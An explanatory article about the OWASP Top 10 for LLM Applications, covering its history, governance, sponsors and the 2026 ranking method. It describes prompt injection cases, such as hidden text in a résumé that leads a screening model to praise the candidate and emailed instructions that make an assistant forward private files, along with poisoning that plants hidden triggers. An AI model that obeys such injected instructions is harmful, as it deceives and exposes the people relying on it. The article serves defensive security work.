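# The OWASP GenAI Security Project and the Leaders of its Top 10 for LLM Applications

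## How did the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications begin?

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (LLM Top 10) is a ranked list of the most serious security risks in software that uses a large language model. A large language model (LLM), such as the kind ChatGPT runs on, is a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text. Steve Wilson, a software executive, started the list in the spring of 2023 under the OWASP Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. The list is now part of a larger effort, which OWASP (2025) renamed the GenAI Security Project in March 2025.

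OWASP predates the current wave of AI by two decades. It says it launched on 1 December 2001, became a US nonprofit in April 2004, and now has more than 275 active projects and 250 local chapters. Its volunteers write free guides, tools and standards for people who build software. Their best-known work is the original OWASP Top 10, which covers web applications. A typical risk on that list is SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form field and the application runs them.

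An OWASP Top 10 is meant to make developers aware of risks. OWASP describes the web list as "primarily an awareness document" and says it is only the bare minimum for a coding or testing standard. Most testing cannot check for some entries, such as insecure design. Organizations have still treated the list as a de facto standard. The list does not certify products, and OWASP neither endorses nor recommends commercial ones, so a vendor that advertises "coverage" of a Top 10 does so without OWASP's backing. The LLM Top 10 is also meant to raise awareness, and OWASP presents it as a starting point for newcomers and a reference for everyone else.

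An LLM application is any software with a language model as a component, such as a support chatbot with access to customer records or a tool that summarizes job applications. Prompt injection is input that makes the model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend. OWASP (2023) gives the example of a recruiting firm that uses an LLM to screen résumés. An applicant uploads a PDF containing an instruction in size-one type, in the same color as the background. The recruiter doesn't notice the instruction, but the model processes it and reports that the candidate is a perfect fit.

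The trick works because instructions and data both reach the model as ordinary language, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. OWASP's volunteers therefore mostly recommend safeguards outside the model, such as limiting its permissions and requiring a person to approve consequential actions like deleting email.

### A draft made with ChatGPT

Wilson was new to security. In an early June 2023 episode of The Application Security Podcast, *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, he described a career in enterprise software that included working on the Java team at Sun Microsystems and on Oracle's database. He was then in his first security job, as chief product officer of Contrast Security, which sells tools for finding flaws in applications, and had been there for two and a half years.

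He gives his fullest account of the list's origin in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on LLM security. In the spring of 2023 he looked for research on vulnerabilities specific to LLMs. He found plenty on AI security in general but very little organized work on language models, though there were scattered papers and blog posts. He collected these and had ChatGPT summarize them, then gave it a few entries from the current web Top 10 and asked it to draft a list for LLMs in the same format.

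Wilson sent the draft to Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP and the author of its first Top 10. (Wilson dates that list to 2001, OWASP to 2003.) He did not mention that a machine had written most of the draft. He wanted to know whether it looked new and worth pursuing. On the podcast, Wilson recalled Williams replying that the draft was better than what most people start with and that Wilson should submit it as an OWASP project.

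Williams was Contrast Security's chief technology officer, so the first expert to review the draft was also Wilson's colleague. On the podcast, Wilson doesn't mention ChatGPT and says he did a lot of research and "just for fun" wrote a top 10 himself. The book is more candid, and he had little reason to invent ChatGPT's involvement.

Accounts differ on how many people were involved at the start. OWASP credits "a small group of security professionals and AI researchers" with spotting the gap in guidance. Infosecurity's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* says Wilson worked alone on version 0.1 over a single weekend, which is consistent with his own account. The group seems to have formed only after OWASP took the project on.

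In a launch notice for OWASP (2023), dated 23 May, Wilson wrote that the foundation's board had "just approved" the project. He argued that nobody had produced a single, vetted resource on LLM threats for programmers and security researchers, and that the web Top 10 did not meet the particular needs of LLM applications. He included a reading list of a dozen articles, many on prompt injection or data poisoning, and invited volunteers to a video call on 31 May.

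### From straw man to version 1.1

Wilson told Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023) that he had expected 10 or 15 people in the world to be interested. About 170 joined the kickoff call, and a week or so later the working group had 260 members. He set the group an eight-week schedule. He explained on the podcast that companies were rushing LLM features to market with no shared knowledge of how to build them safely, and that the field would have changed by the time a list planned for the following year came out.

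Version 0.1, the weekend draft, was what the project called a "straw man", meant for the volunteers to criticize. They first argued about what counts as a vulnerability. Wilson admitted that several entries in his draft involved more human behavior than an OWASP list normally does, and said he was starting to use the term "AI safety" a lot more than "AI security". He had also hoped that somebody in the group, which included people with years of AI security experience at large companies, would know how to stop prompt injection, but nobody had an easy solution. Wilson later compared the attack to phishing, where training helps but never solves the problem, and he expected the list to offer ways to reduce the damage.

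Version 0.5, the first list the group produced together, dates from 1 July 2023. Its entries, which OWASP (2023) released as a preview, are marked "First Published: July 1st, 2023". Trend Micro, a security company, also described one draft from May and an update on 1 July. The project's web page for the announcement is dated 4 May 2023, but that cannot be right. In OWASP's text, Wilson says the public launch was five weeks earlier, and the launch notice went out on 23 May, which places the announcement in the last days of June.

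By then the volunteers had reworked half of Wilson's entries and replaced the other half. Leftover links in the document hint at how much they rearranged the list. The links refer to an earlier list with "Inadequate Sandboxing" in third place and training data poisoning in tenth. In version 0.5, the sandboxing entry is gone and training data poisoning is third.

In the introduction to version 1.1, OWASP (2023) says that after a month of brainstorming, team members wrote up 43 distinct threats, then cut them to ten through several rounds of voting. Infosecurity puts the number of proposed vulnerabilities at more than 45. Version 0.5 already had ten entries, so most of the cutting must have happened in June.

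Version 0.9, the release candidate, followed in July. Sub-teams of at least 12 people had gone through each entry. They merged two entries from version 0.5, apparently "Permission Issues" and "Insecure Plugins", since version 0.9 has a broader plugin entry in their place. That made room for model theft, which had narrowly missed being included earlier. The ten names and their order did not change again before the final release.

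OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 on 1 August 2023, close to Wilson's eight-week target. Its ten entries, from most to least critical, were:

1. **Prompt injection:** crafted input makes the model do something its developer did not intend.
2. **Insecure output handling:** the application passes the model's output to a browser, database or other system without checking it.
3. **Training data poisoning:** someone tampers with the data from which the model learns.
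4. **Model denial of service:** an attacker sends requests so demanding that they slow the service or run up its costs.
5. **Supply chain vulnerabilities:** weaknesses arrive with outside models, datasets, software packages or plugins.
6. **Sensitive information disclosure:** the model reveals confidential data in its answers.
7. **Insecure plugin design:** add-ons that connect the model to other systems accept unsafe input or lack access controls.
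8. **Excessive agency:** the model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs.
9. **Overreliance:** people or systems trust the model's output without checking it.
10. **Model theft:** someone copies or steals a proprietary model.

The early argument about human factors influenced this list. Overreliance in particular is as much a habit of users as a flaw in code. Wilson defended such entries to Infosecurity, saying that these threats are relevant because LLMs are built from human language.

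Ads Dawson, then at the language model company Cohere, led the first update, version 1.1, which came out on 16 October 2023 with the same ten risks in the same order. According to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update*, Dawson's team dealt with 35 suggestions from the community and added the project's first diagram of where the risks arise in a typical LLM application. They also distinguished similar risks more clearly. For instance, insecure output handling concerns what an application does with a model's output before passing it to other systems, while overreliance concerns misplaced trust in the output's accuracy. The editions dated 2025 and 2026 made larger changes.

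### Who made the first list

The project's reported membership grew quickly, but the numbers are easy to misread. The figures below come from the project's own releases, except those for version 1.0, which come from Infosecurity.

| Version | Date | People who signed up | Active contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 July 2023 | over 370 | over 100 |
| 0.9 | July 2023 | over 440 | over 125 |
| 1.0 | 1 August 2023 | over 400 | over 100 |
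| 1.1 | 16 October 2023 | nearly 500 | over 125 |

About 125 is the better estimate of how many people worked on the list, although OWASP's introduction to version 1.1 calls the larger group "an international team of nearly 500 experts". Anyone could join the project's channel on the chat service Slack, and on the podcast Wilson invited listeners to contribute "or even just hang out and lurk." Even 125 may be too high, since the credits in version 1.1 contain just under a hundred names.

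A much smaller group ran things. OWASP lists a core team of 15 people who played key roles in version 1.0 and whom the project then chose to help govern it:

- Steve Wilson of Contrast Security was the overall lead.
- Mike Finch of HackerOne, a company that pays outside hackers to find flaws in its clients' software, was the design lead. Manjesh S also worked there.
- Ads Dawson appears under a later employer, Dreadnode, but worked at Cohere in October 2023.
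- David Rowe came from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Rich Harang from the chipmaker NVIDIA.
- John Sotiropoulos came from the IT company Kainos, Itamar Golan from Prompt Security and Ken Huang from DistributedApps.ai.
- Gavin Klondike represented AI Village, a community of hackers and researchers interested in AI.
- Leon Derczynski was an academic, with posts at the University of Washington and the IT University of Copenhagen.
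- Andy Smith, Eugene Neelou, Kai Greshake and Rachit Sood appear without an employer.

OWASP updated at least one of these affiliations later, so others may also postdate the summer of 2023. Still, it is fairly clear that most of the team were security specialists and that several worked for companies selling products or services in the field. No one is listed as affiliated with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose models many LLM applications used. Greshake had already written about hiding prompt injections in résumés, and the prompt injection entry cites his post.

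Scott Clinton, who now leads the project with Wilson, appears in neither the core team list nor the version 1.1 credits. The earliest record of him in a named role is a core team announcement of 19 April 2024 (OWASP, 2024), which lists him as Industry Engagement and Outreach Lead. He probably joined the leadership in the preceding six months, though he could have been one of the hundreds of uncredited members before that. By November 2024, OWASP (2024) was calling him co-project lead.

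Clinton's title can suggest an earlier start. OWASP's *Scott Clinton* and OWASP (2026) both call him co-founder of the GenAI Security Project, and OWASP (2026) calls Wilson the founder of the Top 10. Wilson started the list in 2023, and the two titles are compatible if "co-founder" refers to the broader project that grew out of the list from 2024 onward.

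## Who leads the project now, and who can overrule them?

The GenAI Security Project has its own board of directors (the project board). In early December 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Leadership & Contributors* page listed five members:

- Scott Clinton, co-chair and co-founder, runs strategy, operations and growth. His profile names no employer but mentions board and advisory roles at technology companies.
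- Steve Wilson, co-chair and founder of the LLM Top 10, is chief product officer at Exabeam, a cybersecurity company.
- Ads Dawson, the technical lead, tests systems by attacking them. His profile names no employer either.
- Sandy Dunn co-leads the work on AI governance and is chief information security officer at Knowtion Health.
- John Sotiropoulos co-leads the work on AI agents and is the founder of Deep Cyber, which secures large AI programs for governments, hospitals and banks.

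All five also sit on the core team, which manages the project. The team has ten other members, most of whom lead initiatives, which are approved lines of work with their own volunteers.

| Core team member | Area | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Rock Lambros | LLM Top 10 | Zenity (also founder of RockCyber) |
| Ron F. Del Rosario | AI agents | SAP |
| Helen Oakley | AI bills of materials (inventories of what an AI system contains) | SAP |
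| Dmitry Raidman | AI bills of materials | Cybeats |
| Rachel James | Threat intelligence | AbbVie |
| Bryan Nakayama | Threat intelligence | UnitedHealth Group |
| Jason Ross | Red teaming (testing by simulated attack) | Salesforce |
| Sonu Kumar | Red teaming | Not given |
| Emmanuel Guilherme | Data security | An unnamed multinational |
| Talesh Seeparsan | Translation | Not given |

Only Wilson, Dawson and Sotiropoulos remain from the 15-person core team behind version 1.0.

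It is unclear whether Clinton and Wilson still share the chair. In its September 2026 release, OWASP called Clinton "chair and co-founder" and Wilson a "board member". In March, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) had still called Clinton co-chair, as did Security Weekly's *Keeping Up With the OWASP GenAI Project*, a podcast page from that spring. The leadership page lists both men as co-chairs, but parts of it are old. Wilson's profile, for example, still credits him with assembling "over 400 experts", a figure from 2023. Neither the page nor the September release explains the difference in titles. The answer matters little because the project's written rules don't mention a chair, let alone give one an extra vote.

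### From a list to an umbrella project

In 2024, the project's work expanded beyond what its name described. According to OWASP, volunteers who had started with a list of risks were by then also writing a governance checklist for security executives, advice on deepfakes and a guide to security products. Wilson explained on Security Weekly's *Inside the OWASP GenAI Security Project* why the project had to serve more people than developers. Meanwhile, OWASP's project committee, which helps oversee the foundation's projects, had suggested a new name that would make the umbrella structure clearer.

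The renaming became linked to a promotion to Flagship status, which OWASP reserves for projects it considers mature and strategically important. On 25 February 2025, Steve Springett, then vice chair of the OWASP Foundation's elected Global Board, asked the committee to review the LLM Top 10 and the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate AI security project, for that status (Springett, 2025, *Flagship status for two AI projects*).

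Clinton replied the next day that the project was about to take its new name in response to the committee's earlier feedback. The Top 10 would become one of several initiatives, which he said would protect its integrity as a separate publication. He also offered the committee an updated "business review" and mentioned five new sponsors in the past month. Starr Brown, the foundation's director of projects, added that the project planned a year of co-branding to keep its recognition in the market.

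On 27 February, Björn Kimminich reported back from the committee's meeting. He wrote that Flagship status was separate from OWASP's ordinary maturity levels (Incubator, Lab and Production) and was "a board decision exclusively", since it could depend on strategic or political factors the committee couldn't see. Springett pointed out that the committee's charter required it to evaluate such requests and make a recommendation. If the committee lacked the insight to do that, he wrote, the charter should change. He said he would bring a motion to the Global Board himself.

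Nobody in the exchange disputed that the Global Board had the final say. They disagreed over whether the committee had to advise the board first, and the thread ends without the committee giving any advice. A month later, on 27 March, OWASP announced the new name and the promotion. Andrew van der Stock, the foundation's director, said in the announcement that a Global Board vote must confirm any Flagship project. Clinton could lobby for the status, but neither he nor his colleagues could grant it.

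### Who can vote out whom

The project's leaders presented new governance structures at an open meeting on 26 March 2025, the day before the announcement (OWASP GenAI Security Project, *Ep.33 Meeting Mar 26 2025*, 2025). The written rules, in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Project Governance*, adapt a "meritocratic" model by Ross Gardler and Gabriel Hanganu, in which people earn authority through sustained work on the project. The table compares these rules with those for the Global Board.

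| Office | Who chooses the holder | Term | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project board member | Simple majority of the project board and core team | Two years, staggered | Two-thirds of the project board |
| Operational or technical lead | The project board | No fixed term; one year desired | Two-thirds of the project board |
| Initiative lead | Simple majority of the core team and project board, by approving the lead's proposal | No fixed term; one year desired | Two-thirds of the core team or of the project board |
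| Global Board member | OWASP's individual members, one vote each | Two years | A majority vote of those members, or a majority of the other directors for conduct against the foundation's interests |

The rules do not specify whether directors may vote on their own removal from the project board. If they may, removing Wilson or Clinton takes four of the five votes, so the two men could block either's removal by voting together. Otherwise, the votes of the other three directors would be enough.

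The core team cannot remove a director mid-term, but it can elect a replacement when the seat is up for election. It could remove Sotiropoulos as co-lead of the agent initiative, but he would keep his seat on the project board. If all 15 people on the leadership page vote in an election, eight make a majority, so the ten who are not directors could elect someone the whole project board opposed. They could not replace all the directors at once because the terms are staggered.

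The core team's power to choose the project board's directors is a limited check on them. The board appoints the operational and technical leads, who then help to elect the board, and a two-thirds vote of the directors can dismiss anyone on the core team. The directors can also change the election rules, so they could remove the core team's power to choose them. One passage of the governance rules expects core team members to "approve changes to the governance model", but the section on amendments allows the board to "unilaterally revise the governance at any time". Anyone else who wants an amendment needs a review by the core team and then ratification by the board.

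The project makes most decisions without a vote, through "lazy consensus". A community member posts a proposal, and others have at least 72 hours to object. If nobody does, they may assume that everyone accepts it. An objection leads to a community discussion, so an ordinary contributor can delay a decision but not force its outcome. If discussion doesn't settle the disagreement, it goes to the initiative lead, then to the core team and finally to the project board.

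Matters that affect the project's strategy or legal standing need a formal vote, with at least 51% of the group present. Everyone may give an opinion, but only initiative leads, core team members and directors have binding votes. Anyone who wants to lead a new initiative submits a short proposal with goals, a team, a roadmap and a free version. The core team aims to review it within four weeks. Both the core team and the project board then vote over 72 hours. If an initiative becomes inactive or loses its lead, the project board decides whether to retire it.

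The *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Charter* calls the project "decentralized" and "community-driven". Those terms fit the writing of the guidance, which any volunteer may join, but they fit the control of the project less well, because about 15 people hold all the binding votes. One clear advantage of this arrangement, in a field full of competing vendors, is that a company cannot swing an election by signing up many employees.

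A much wider group elects the Global Board. Under the foundation's bylaws (OWASP, 2024), every individual member in good standing can vote and run for a seat. The board's seven members generally meet in public every month and record the meetings, according to OWASP's *Global Board* page. Contributors to the GenAI Security Project don't have to be OWASP members. Joining lets them vote for the board, but not for the project's leaders.

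### What the Global Board can do to a project

Within the project, the project board is "the highest decision-making body" under the project's rules. Under OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021), projects are not legal entities, and the board cannot open a bank account or sign a contract with a company. The renaming also needed the foundation's approval.

The same policy gives the Global Board ultimate oversight of every project. If the board, the foundation's staff or the project committee finds that a leader has broken the policy despite "support and outreach", the leader may be suspended or removed and lose access to OWASP's systems. Disputes go first to the project committee, then to the executive director and finally to the Global Board. Under the bylaws, the board can also change the policy by a two-thirds vote. Clinton, Wilson and their colleagues cannot override these provisions by amending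 the project's own rules.

The foundation normally leaves projects alone. Each project picks its own two to five official leaders. Under OWASP's *Project Handbook*, projects add or remove a leader by editing a file. The policy's stated ground for removing leaders is a breach of the rules, and it does not mention disagreement over content. If the Global Board disliked the order of the LLM Top 10, it would have to go beyond its usual role to change it.

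The volunteers could also leave and continue the guidance elsewhere, since OWASP's licenses let anyone copy it. Their version would not be an OWASP project, which would be a serious loss because the list owes much of its standing to the OWASP name.

The Global Board has changed a project's status before. OWASP (2016) described community complaints that a company had used the OWASP Benchmark, a test suite for security tools, to market its own product. Several directors met the project's leaders and the company in October 2015, and the board spent a two-hour meeting on the problem in November. On 9 December it moved the Benchmark back to Incubator status until the project could show that it was independent of vendors and had several community supporters. It also decided to apply both requirements to all projects. The board did not announce removing anyone or rewriting the tool. If similar complaints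 arose about the GenAI Security Project, the obvious equivalent would be the loss of its Flagship status.

### Sponsors, employers and the list

The project has taken money from companies in its own field since November 2024, when OWASP (2024) announced a sponsorship program alongside the 2025 edition of the list, citing the foundation's limited resources. The program began with three levels (Gold, Silver and a Corporate level for companies that already sponsored OWASP globally) and eleven sponsors, including Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Lakera and Prompt Security.

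Two levels remain. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Sponsorship Comittment* page, misspelled in the original, gives these annual prices:

| Sponsor's size | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 employees | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| Up to 1,000 employees | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Startup with less than $30 million in venture funding | $22,500 | $7,500 |

Sponsors get their logo in each document the project produces, joint webinars, access to media partners and badges for their own marketing, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Become A Sponsor* page. When a larger company buys a sponsor, the buyer has 60 days to pay the difference in price. The project has probably used that clause, since it counted five former sponsors that bigger security companies had bought by March 2026. It presented the purchases as a sign that its frameworks influence the market, but they don't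 show this.

The November 2024 release and three later ones together name 31 different sponsors. Most sell security products or services, though the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Announces Nine New Sponsors* (2025) also lists ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. The money goes toward operations, research, outreach and education. Outreach can include paid publicity. The project sponsored both Security Weekly segments in which Wilson and Clinton described its work, so those were closer to advertising than to independent interviews.

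The foundation invoices sponsors and holds the money, including the funds covered by the project board's power to approve budgets. Under OWASP's *Donations Policy* (2020), the foundation may spend a donation as it sees fit unless the donor gives at least $1,000 and restricts its use. It keeps 10% of a restricted gift, and the restriction lapses on any money unspent after twelve months. The policy does not specify how these rules apply to the sponsorship program. In practice, the Global Board seems willing to let the project spend what it raises. According to the minutes in OWASP's *March 2026 Videoconference* (2026), directors discussed the larger sums that the GenAI project was raising and spending, and planned to track projects' income and costs separately.

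One sponsor has little financial leverage over the foundation as a whole. Even $35,000 is less than 1% of the roughly $4.8 million in income that the Global Board budgeted for 2026. That amount could matter more to the project, whose own budget is much smaller.

The same companies supply the project's money, labor and leaders, which is the better reason for concern. In the project's March 2026 release, executives at Capsule Security and NeuralTrust described their companies as sponsors and contributors. Fujitsu's head of security research said the company contributed to OWASP's guidelines and used the project's work to develop its security products. The project also publishes a directory of AI security products and criteria for choosing red-teaming vendors, where a favorable mention could be worth a lot to a sponsor.

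Some of the leads work for companies with a commercial interest in the list. Wilson is a senior executive at Exabeam, and Lambros, who co-leads the LLM Top 10, is director of AI standards and governance at Zenity. When the 2026 edition moved excessive agency up to third place, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury said in OWASP's release that this "tells enterprises where to start" and recommended containing what an agent can reach. His comment shows how a ranking can help a company that employs one of the list's leads, but it is not evidence that Lambros favored the entry, and the advice may well be right.

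The project has several safeguards against company influence, and they vary in strength. On its sponsorship page, the project promises that sponsorship "does not impact project governance", and under the Project Policy, leaders hold their roles as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. The guidance is free to read and credits its contributors by name, so outsiders can look for patterns. Many of the sponsors also compete with one another, which makes it hard for any one of them to tilt a document toward its own product. That competition does less to prevent a bias they might all share, such as overstating how dangerous AI applications are.

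OWASP's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) covers everyone who takes part in OWASP, and its summary includes a general duty to declare conflicts and step away from the decisions concerned. The detailed duties apply only to OWASP's directors, principal officers and employees, and to members of committees with powers delegated by the Global Board. They concern financial interests in organizations that do business with OWASP. Project leads probably don't fall into any of those groups. A lead whose employer would benefit from a higher ranking for some risk also does not clearly have a "financial interest" in the policy's sense. The project's own rules contain no procedure for recusal.

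The current version of OWASP's *Antitrust, Anti Corruption, and Competition Policy*, from December 2025, binds only members of the Global Board. In a draft revision open for comment until 11 June 2026, the foundation proposed that project leaders and contributors avoid "gifts, payments, or influence from vendors".

These policies, minutes and announcements contain no evidence that a sponsor has changed an entry, a ranking or a recommendation. Such evidence would not normally appear in them, so its absence is weak reassurance. A public register of the leads' financial interests and recusals would be more useful, but the project's rules do not require one.

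## How do the leaders decide which risks make the list?

About 15 people control the GenAI Security Project, but hundreds of practitioners vote on how it ranks risks. Through the 2025 edition, those votes alone determined the order of the LLM Top 10. For the 2026 edition, the leads also counted recorded incidents, so they had to choose which records to use, how to sort them and how much weight to give them.

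The 2025 edition came out on 18 November 2024. It added two risks to the 2023 list, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide by Respan, which sells tests for AI agents. The first, system prompt leakage, is the exposure of instructions a developer gives the model before any user's message. The second, vector and embedding weaknesses, covers flaws in search systems that find documents for a model by turning text into lists of numbers and comparing them. To make room, the volunteers moved model theft into unbounded consumption, a wider version of the old denial-of-service entry, and divided insecure plugin design between excessive agency and supply chain. They also renamed overreliance as misinformation, shifting the focus toward wrong output and away from the people who trust it.

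Rock Lambros and Sandy Dunn discussed these changes on the ITSPmagazine podcast *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* and explained why LLM security differs from traditional software security. Lambros then led the next edition with Wilson.

### What moved in 2026

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) page gives the new edition's date as 3 August 2026.

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | What the 2026 entry covers |
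|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behavior, now including instructions hidden in images or audio |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data that escapes through answers, logs, tool calls or even response times |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Compromised outside models, data or software, including model files that are not what they claim to be |
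| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training data, retrieved data or later fine-tuning, sometimes to plant a hidden trigger |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that slows the service, runs up its costs or lets someone copy the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong but believable output that a person or program acts on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions, tool descriptions and other text that users are not meant to see (formerly system prompt leakage) |
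| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search, such as one customer's query retrieving another's documents |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Unchecked output that reaches other software, including insecure code from AI assistants |

Only the top two risks kept their places. Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places. Excessive agency rose three, although *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, calls it the biggest climb.

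The growth of AI agents helps explain both moves. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, another security company, that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, such as calling other services, running code and retrying failed steps, all at the owner's expense. An attacker can therefore run up a large bill with a cheap request, and limiting the number of requests won't prevent it. The 2026 entry also recommends spending caps and automatic cutoffs.

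Improper output handling fell from fifth to last even though its entry grew. Advait Patel, who created the security tool OWASP DockSec, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. That is plausible, but the rankings alone don't show whether it is right, because a risk can fall in rank whether it is growing, shrinking or staying the same.

The leads also decided not to create new categories. They put attacks through images and audio under prompt injection, substituted model files under supply chain, and insecure code from AI assistants under improper output handling. According to Respan, they did this because thin new categories would have fragmented the list. The choice probably affected the ranking too, because a broad entry covers more incidents than a narrow one.

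The new order changed the entries' numbers, so readers of an old test report that omits the year can mistake one risk for another. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026. OWASP added to the confusion by describing the 2025 edition as the latest version on its main page for the list until at least 12 August.

### How the incidents count

Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project first made the list, and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to influence the ranking. The project gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built programs, called classifiers, to assign each record to a category. They could sort 6,639 records (86%), and the rest had too little detail.

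The leads gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. They explained that the list is meant to reflect a consensus, and that one noisy year of data should not override the judgment of hundreds of people. They intended the incidents' quarter to be enough to move an entry by one tier when the vote and the incidents differed widely.

That caution seems justified, because the incident count is a rough measure of risk. A vulnerability database records known software flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them, while a harm database records things that went wrong. A simple count gives a researcher's bug report the same weight as a serious loss of customer data. The classifiers also make mistakes, and the accounts by ReversingLabs, Invicti and Respan don't give their error rate.

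Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* says the vote and the incidents "correspond closely" for sensitive information disclosure. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted by OWASP, said instead that the clearest match was on excessive agency. Invicti makes both claims. Both can be true if sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly on the two measures and both measures pushed excessive agency upward.

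### Why a simple average cannot produce this ranking

Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten by incidents alone. Averaging each risk's vote and incident ranks, with the vote counted three times as heavily, would not produce the published list.

Suppose that prompt injection ranked 11th by incidents, the best position outside the top ten. Its score, where lower is better, would be:

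0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

If sensitive information disclosure ranked second on both measures, its score would be:

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2

If sensitive information disclosure ranked second in both the vote and the incidents, a plain average would put it well ahead of prompt injection. The published accounts say that its two ranks agreed, but not that both were second, so this doesn't quite prove that the leads used another method. Still, prompt injection could win under a plain average only if the runner-up in the vote ranked ninth or lower by incidents, which is hard to reconcile with an edition in which the vote and the incidents agreed about the second entry.

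The leads may have averaged scores instead of ranks. Ranks don't show the margin between entries, and prompt injection could have won the vote by a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that it scored 100 out of 100 in the vote and 5 for incidents, while sensitive information disclosure scored 70 and 90. The weighted totals would be 76.25 and 75, and prompt injection would stay first. The leads' remark about moving an entry "a tier" suggests they may instead have grouped the risks into tiers and used the incidents to adjust the groups.

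The leads may also have used their own judgment. Invicti says prompt injection kept first place mainly because the leads had an explanation for its low incident count. According to ReversingLabs, however, the weights given to the vote and the incidents determined every final rank, in which case prompt injection did not need the explanation to stay first. ReversingLabs, Invicti and Respan all report the weights but not the formula. An outsider would need the formula, the vote totals and the incident counts to check the order.

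### Do good defenses hide prompt injection?

The leads call their explanation the "defense effect". Developers know about prompt injection and work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. On this view, the count is low because of money spent on defense, and it is a poor measure of how dangerous the attack would be without that spending.

This point has some merit. Few houses burn down in a city with a good fire service, but the city would be unwise to close its fire stations. Prompt injection is also the oldest and best-known attack specific to language models, so it has probably attracted more defensive work than most of the other entries.

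The explanation has two weaknesses, though. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of confidential data, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high by incidents, so the leads would need to explain why defenses reduce only the prompt injection count. They also argue that no defense against prompt injection is reliable, which makes it less clear that defenses could push it out of the top ten. Both claims could be true if defenses stop most ordinary attacks but fail against determined attackers, or if companies limit the damage so well that a successful injection never becomes a reportable incident.

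A more mundane explanation is that the classifiers filed many injections under other names. Prompt injection is a way into a system, while several other entries describe what happens next. A diagram in the 2026 edition shows this distinction, with ways in on the outside, amplifiers such as excessive agency in the middle and final impacts at the center. If an attacker hides instructions in an email and an assistant follows them by forwarding private files, the incident involves prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. A classifier that gives each incident one label could easily label this one as sensitive information disclosure, the part the victim notices.

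Underreporting is a third possibility. A company may not realize that hidden text caused its agent's strange behavior, or may fix the problem without telling anyone. Practitioners may also overrate prompt injection because they hear about it so often.

Several kinds of data could separate these explanations:

- **Attempts and successes.** Companies could report how many injections they detect, how many succeed and how many cause harm. The defense effect predicts many attempts and few successes.
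- **Differences in defense.** Researchers could compare similar applications with strong and weak protection. If defenses explain the low count, weakly protected applications should suffer many more successful attacks.
- **Causes and consequences.** The project could label each of its 6,639 incidents with every risk involved. If prompt injection then rose sharply, single labels would be the likelier explanation.
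- **Private records.** Insurers and firms that investigate breaches see cases that never reach a public database. If injections were much more common in their files, the public count would be too low, although defenses might not be the reason.

The labeling test would be the easiest, since the project already has the records. Without such evidence, the defense effect is a reasonable guess, and it would be a mistake to treat the low count as a measure of how well defenses work.

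### Why the voters rated misinformation so low

Misinformation had the widest gap between the two measures. Voters placed it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents. Its final place of seventh would fit a weighted average. For example, if it came ninth in the vote and second by incidents, and the vote counted for 75%, it would score 7.25.

The leads warn that a wrong answer becomes a wrong action when it drives a decision or a tool call, and that this happens more often than voters assume. Invicti suggests that many teams still judge the risk by how people used language models in the past. In its example, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files a critical report about it, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. If the assistant can also change live systems, the same error could do much more damage.

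The gap may partly come from who votes and what the project counts. Security specialists are used to thinking about attackers, but a model can be wrong without being attacked. A database of AI harms is likely to include false statements by chatbots. The project could test this explanation by publishing separate counts for the vulnerability databases and the harm database. If nearly all the misinformation cases came from the harm database, the votes and the incident records would mostly be measuring different things.

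In the two disagreements, the leads read a low count for prompt injection as an undercount and a high count for misinformation as a warning. Both readings may be correct, but each supports more concern about the risk. A stricter method would state in advance what pattern of incidents would lead the project to rank a risk lower even though practitioners fear it.

### From preventing injection to limiting the harm

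Wilson has changed how he talks about prompt injection. He told ReversingLabs that when the list first came out, the attack seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers can largely avoid. They do so with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data.

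He now considers prompt injection unavoidable. Developers keep making models more resistant, but he believes attackers are improving faster. He was already moving toward this view when he compared prompt injection to phishing.

The 2026 edition concludes that developers should "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They should assume an attacker will eventually succeed and design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks.

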